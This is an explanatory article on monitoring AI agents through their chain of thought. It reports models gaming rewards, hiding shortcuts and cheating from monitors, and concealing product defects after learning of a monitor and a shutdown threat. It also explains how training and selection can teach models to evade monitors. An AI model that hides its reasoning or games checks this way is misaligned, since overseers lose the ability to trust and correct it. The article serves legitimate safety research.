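With an extra reward of 10 and a penalty of 50, a violation raises the agent's expected reward if the monitor notices fewer than 20% of violations. Training can raise the agent's reward by making it obey or by making its violations harder to notice, but only the second keeps the extra reward. A larger penalty makes obedience more attractive, but it also makes successful hiding more valuable. The paper concludes that further training can make such an agent less safe, and that a better monitor helps but doesn't remove the incentive to hide violations.

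Selecting agents by how often a monitor flags them can have a similar effect, even if the monitor's output is never used in the reward. Suppose a developer trains two versions of an agent and releases the one that the monitor flags less often. The first misbehaves in 2% of tasks and the monitor catches 80% of those cases, so it flags 1.6% of tasks. The second misbehaves in 4% of tasks, but its reasoning reveals less and the monitor catches only 20% of those cases, so it flags 0.8% of tasks. The developer releases the second version, which misbehaves twice as often.

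This pressure is much weaker than training. Choosing among eight versions conveys at most three bits of information about the monitor, whereas a training run can use millions of scored outputs. The pressure accumulates, though, if a developer keeps adjusting and retesting a model until the monitor stops flagging it.

### Google's accidental penalty

In October 2026, Google published figures on the effect of penalizing a model's reasoning directly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's chain of thought. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

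The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During the run, words related to hacking became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the drop in hacking-related words.

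Measuring how often the model wrote about shortcuts would have shown a 61% improvement, even though the cheating got worse. The reasoning still had some use to a monitor, since the model mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts. But if the number of shortcuts grew by 26%, as the features that accompany them did, the number left unmentioned roughly quadrupled, while the number mentioned fell by only about a tenth.

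Google concludes that developers shouldn't penalize a model for what it writes in its reasoning. This takes some discipline, because it applies even when the model writes down a plan to cheat. Developers can still use what they read to fix the task that rewarded cheating.

The advice was not new. According to Naru News, OpenAI saw the same pattern in 2025 when it deliberately penalized another model's reasoning. The model cheated less but stopped writing about the cheating it still did. That July, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called the ability to read a model's reasoning a fragile opportunity and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Shah and Dragan make the same case in an essay for Google's DeepMind Institute.

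Developers who accept this advice have still gone against it by mistake. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, lists several cases at Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. In the most recent, a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the program that calculated its reward. The same error had affected two earlier models, and Anthropic took a long time to notice it.

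OpenAI had similar accidents with several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear loss of monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict a model's misbehaviour from what it sees. The paper doesn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and OpenAI still expects that enough training pressure on the chain of thought would damage monitorability. Redwood's staff read a draft, and OpenAI revised it to address their main criticisms, according to Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

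Google's and OpenAI's results are compatible. A penalty aimed at shortcuts gives a model a direct incentive to stop mentioning them, while a reward program that merely sees some of the reasoning may give it little incentive to do so. Nobody has published enough about accidental exposure to say how much is safe.

### Rewards that favour the wrong behaviour

Keeping the monitor and the reasoning out of the reward may not be enough to keep a model's chain of thought monitorable. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained models without a monitor, using a reward that depended only on the final output and favoured something other than what the instructions asked for.

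| Task | Instruction | What the reward favoured | Cheating after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Stay within a word limit | Going over the limit | 100% |
| Judging | Score two answers that people liked equally | Preferring the answer by Google's Gemini to the one by Claude | 93–100% |
| Coding | Pass all the tests | Passing at least one test and failing at least one | 59–67% |

The ranges cover three open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Copies trained on the correct reward never cheated on the first two tasks. They met the definition of cheating on 11% to 15% of coding problems, mostly because their programs contained ordinary mistakes.

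A language model then read each request and the tested model's reasoning, and judged whether that model was pursuing the stated task. It flagged only 18% of the cheating on average. In the writing task, a model could plan in its reasoning to stay within the length limit and then write three times as much. In the judging task, models rarely mentioned who had written the answers. In some of the coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

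Yan and Hewitt's explanation is that a model reasons mainly about its prompt, while training shapes the output towards whatever earns reward, so the model can learn a rewarded habit without mentioning it in its reasoning. A stronger monitor helped a little on writing and coding tasks, where the reasoning contained a list of topics or a draft program to check. It didn't help on judging tasks, because the reasoning contained no sign of the habit.

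The rewards in this experiment were extreme because they never favored correct behavior, whereas a flawed reward for real coding tasks still favors correct programs most of the time. To test whether the open contradiction between prompt and reward mattered, Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt but kept rewarding long answers. Two of the three models became even harder to monitor. The third became easier to monitor because it listed more topics in advance, which hinted at a long answer.

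The monitor also never saw the outputs. Counting the words would have caught all the cheating in the writing task. The experiment shows that reasoning can be a poor guide to behaviour, which matters most when the behaviour is hard to check.

Yan and Hewitt also tried to make the models write about what they were doing. They collected outputs and their rewards from different stages of the first training run, and used another language model to generate eight possible descriptions of what the reward favoured. They kept the description that most improved an untrained model's reward. They then repeated the training, adding this description to the prompt for half of the attempts, and taught the model to reproduce the resulting reasoning without the description.

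The monitor flagged 85% of the cheating, up from 18%. One model wrote "We need to produce buggy solution" before doing so. False alarms also increased among models trained on the correct reward, mostly in the judging task. Under the correct description for that task, the model had to aim for a near tie regardless of quality, and the monitor flagged this as misbehaviour.

The models still cheated on 79% of outputs, down from 87%. A developer who reads that the reward "favors the response authored by Gemini" would do better to fix the reward, so the description may be more useful than the second round of training.

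### Training reasoning to stay informative

A different approach is to train the reasoning so that it says more about the output, whatever the output is. The theory comes from an earlier paper by the same group that tested the probes, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026). It asks how much more accurately the best possible monitor could judge an output if it read the reasoning as well as the prompt. With δ for the gain in accuracy:

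δ ≤ √(2 × *I*)

Here *I* is the mutual information between the reasoning and the property of interest, such as whether a program cheats. It measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about that property once the prompt is known. If *I* is 0.02 (in natural units), a monitor gains at most 20 percentage points by reading the reasoning. If *I* is zero, it gains nothing. Like the total variation bound for text detectors, this limit applies to every monitor.

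Real monitors do worse than the best possible monitor because they may misinterpret what the reasoning implies about the output, or interpret it correctly but misjudge whether the output is acceptable. Anwar and colleagues expect the second problem to be the main one for now, because current models are bad at hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. If a model did develop a private code, its best monitor would be a copy of itself.

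A developer rarely knows in advance which kind of misbehaviour to look for. Anwar and colleagues therefore reward reasoning that is informative about the whole output. For each prompt *x*, the model makes *n* attempts, each with a chain of thought *z* and an output *o*. Attempt *i* then earns:

*r*ᵢ = (1 / length of *o*ᵢ) × [ log *p*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ᵢ) − log( (1/*n*) Σₖ *p*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ₖ) ) ]

The first term is the log probability of an output after its own reasoning. The second is the log of the average probability of the same output after the reasoning from each of the *n* attempts. If the model writes "Output code" as its reasoning every time, the two terms are equal and the reward is zero. Suppose there are four attempts, and an output has a probability of 0.4 after its own reasoning and 0.02 after the reasoning from each of the other three. The average is 0.115, and the difference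 in logs is about 1.25 before dividing by length.

The training has two further rules. One focuses training on the least informative chains of thought, so that a model can't score well by writing thorough explanations for a few easy prompts. The other penalizes changes in which outputs follow a given chain of thought, which discourages the model from inventing a private code. The training doesn't use a monitor, so the model has no particular one to learn to evade.

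For the hardest test, the researchers first spoiled a model on purpose. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen to write short programs that passed two visible tests, while avoiding flags from a monitor that read its reasoning. A hidden test revealed whether each program really worked. They then applied their method and some variations on it:

| Version of the model | Programs that cheat | Programs that work | Cheating caught | False positive rate |
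|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoiled model | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After the full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| After a reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| After the method without the penalty against private codes | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

With the spoiled model, the monitor flagged cheating programs less often than other programs, so a flag was weak evidence against cheating. After the full method, a flag raised the odds that a program was cheating almost tenfold. The average chain of thought also grew from 53 to 237 tokens, but the model rewarded for length wrote just as much and remained almost as hard to monitor.

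Most of the improvement came from the model cheating less. Uncaught cheating fell from 85% of all programs to about 17%, and it would still have fallen to 26% if the monitor had kept catching only 1.4% of cases. The researchers found that the spoiled model could already write correct programs when its reasoning described a proper solution, and the training made such reasoning more common.

The method also helped models that nobody had spoiled. On the test of predicting unsafe answers, it raised the language-model monitor's score from 64% to 75% and the probe's from 71% to 80%.

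All this is promising but far from a working safeguard. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating by a small model writing short programs. Anwar and colleagues say more work is needed to establish whether the gains survive further training and deliberate attempts at evasion, the conditions that weakened text detectors most. The method would also require a lot of computation for agents that take many steps, because it has to score each output against many alternative chains of thought.

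### How agents differ from AI text

An AI developer owns both the agent and the monitor, so it can keep the monitor's verdicts out of the agent's training. No text detector has a comparable advantage. A school, for example, can't stop anyone from training a humanizer on a commercial detector's verdicts. Keeping the verdicts out of training removes the most effective attack in the research on text, which is to train directly on the detector's scores. But the accidents at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic show that this separation takes care to maintain, and Yan and Hewitt's experiment shows that it doesn't guarantee informative reasoning.

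#### Many chances to observe

A developer can watch the same model perform millions of tasks, so, like a social network with thousands of posts, it has far more evidence than a university with one essay. Suppose an agent sabotages one task in 1,000 and the monitor catches only 10% of these acts. Over 50,000 tasks, the agent would commit about 50 acts of sabotage, and the monitor would have about a 0.5% chance of missing them all. One confirmed case can be enough for the developer to withdraw the model everywhere.

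That calculation assumes that each act has an independent 10% chance of being caught. Copies of a model tend to misbehave in the same way, so a monitor that can't recognize that behavior may miss all 50 acts. Repetition also helps a developer learn what a model is like, but not stop a particular act, which is a problem if a single success would be disastrous.

#### What a flag costs

When a monitor flags an agent, the developer can pause the task, read the full record, and run the agent again in the same situation to see what it does. A false alarm mainly causes delay and takes up reviewers' time, and nobody has to prove their innocence. A developer, like a company that screens requests, can therefore accept far more false alarms than a school should.

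This advantage disappears if training penalizes the agent for being flagged, or if flags pile up faster than people can read them, as misconduct referrals did at Australian Catholic University.

#### Harm has effects

AI text can in principle be identical to human text, but a harmful act always differs from a harmless one in its effects. An agent that steals data has to send the data somewhere, and one that sabotages a program has to leave it broken. If a monitor could see all the effects, the total variation distance between harmful and harmless acts would never shrink to zero.

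A developer who can check an effect directly, as with a word count or a hidden test, doesn't need to interpret the agent's reasoning.

But a monitor often can't detect the effects in time, or at all. A flaw planted in a program may do nothing for months. Data may leave through a system that the monitor doesn't cover. In 2026, outside testers found gaps in one developer's deployed monitoring, and the developer widened its coverage.

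A monitor that reads one output at a time will miss some effects. In the judging task, any single preference for Gemini's answer looked reasonable, but an unbiased judge would prefer Gemini's answer ten times in a row only about once in 1,000 tries. A monitor that tallied verdicts by each answer's author would soon detect the pattern.

#### Models that know about monitors

Unlike an essay generator, which evades a detector because someone trained or instructed it to, a capable agent might evade a monitor because it has learned that monitors exist. Anwar and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which a 120-billion-parameter model was trained on invented documents. The first documents taught it to conceal product defects from customers. Later ones described a monitor that read its chain of thought and a threat to shut the model down if the monitor found signs of concealment. The documents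 contained no examples of disguised reasoning, and the training did not use rewards.

The model then denied the defect in 56% of conversations about a faulty product, and a monitor caught only 40% of these denials. The researchers' training method reduced the denials to 25% and raised the share caught to 93%. So the concealment could be reversed, at least in a model that developers knew was concealing something.

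Current models may not conceal much by default, but some can do so when asked. Anwar and colleagues cite Google's finding that Gemini 4 Argon usually writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when instructed. Cheng points out that an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, controls its chain of thought better than any current model, and that nobody knew about this ability at its release because the test for it didn't exist.

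Written reasoning may also become less important to how models work. OpenAI's Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it do some of its thinking without writing it out, according to press reports collected in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). Safety researchers say that it reasons less in visible text as a result. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist was among those who asked developers in 2025 to report such changes. If this continues, monitors will have to rely more on actions and internal activity. Text detectors don't have this problem, because they examine finished text, which is always available.

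#### Rare harm and frequent false alarms

Serious misbehaviour by an agent should be far rarer than AI-written essays, which made up one in ten in the example of 10,000 essays. Suppose 10 tasks in a million are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of them with a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 9 harmful tasks and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. At the error rates Anwar and colleagues reached on their spoiled model, the monitor would flag about 4 harmful tasks and 39,000 harmless ones.

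A developer could check 1,000 flags per million tasks but perhaps not 39,000. A second monitor can shorten the list, much as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers pass suspicious exchanges from a check that uses little compute to a stronger one. If the second monitor also caught 90% of harmful tasks, had a false positive rate of 1%, and made independent errors, about 8 harmful and 10 harmless tasks would still be flagged. Two language models that read the same misleading reasoning probably won't make independent errors, so the second monitor should look at something else, such as the agent's internal activity or the state of the files it changed.

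False alarms also weaken the argument from many observations. The ten harmful tasks raise the share of flagged tasks only from 0.1% to about 0.1009%. The developer would need to watch roughly 110 million tasks and know the monitor's false positive rate almost exactly to distinguish that increase clearly from chance, so counting flags can't replace investigating them.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends treating chain-of-thought monitoring as one layer of defence among several. It also wants developers to agree on standard tests of monitorability and publish the results for each model. Outsiders could then see whether a new model's reasoning had become less informative, which they can't determine from a drop in the number of flags.
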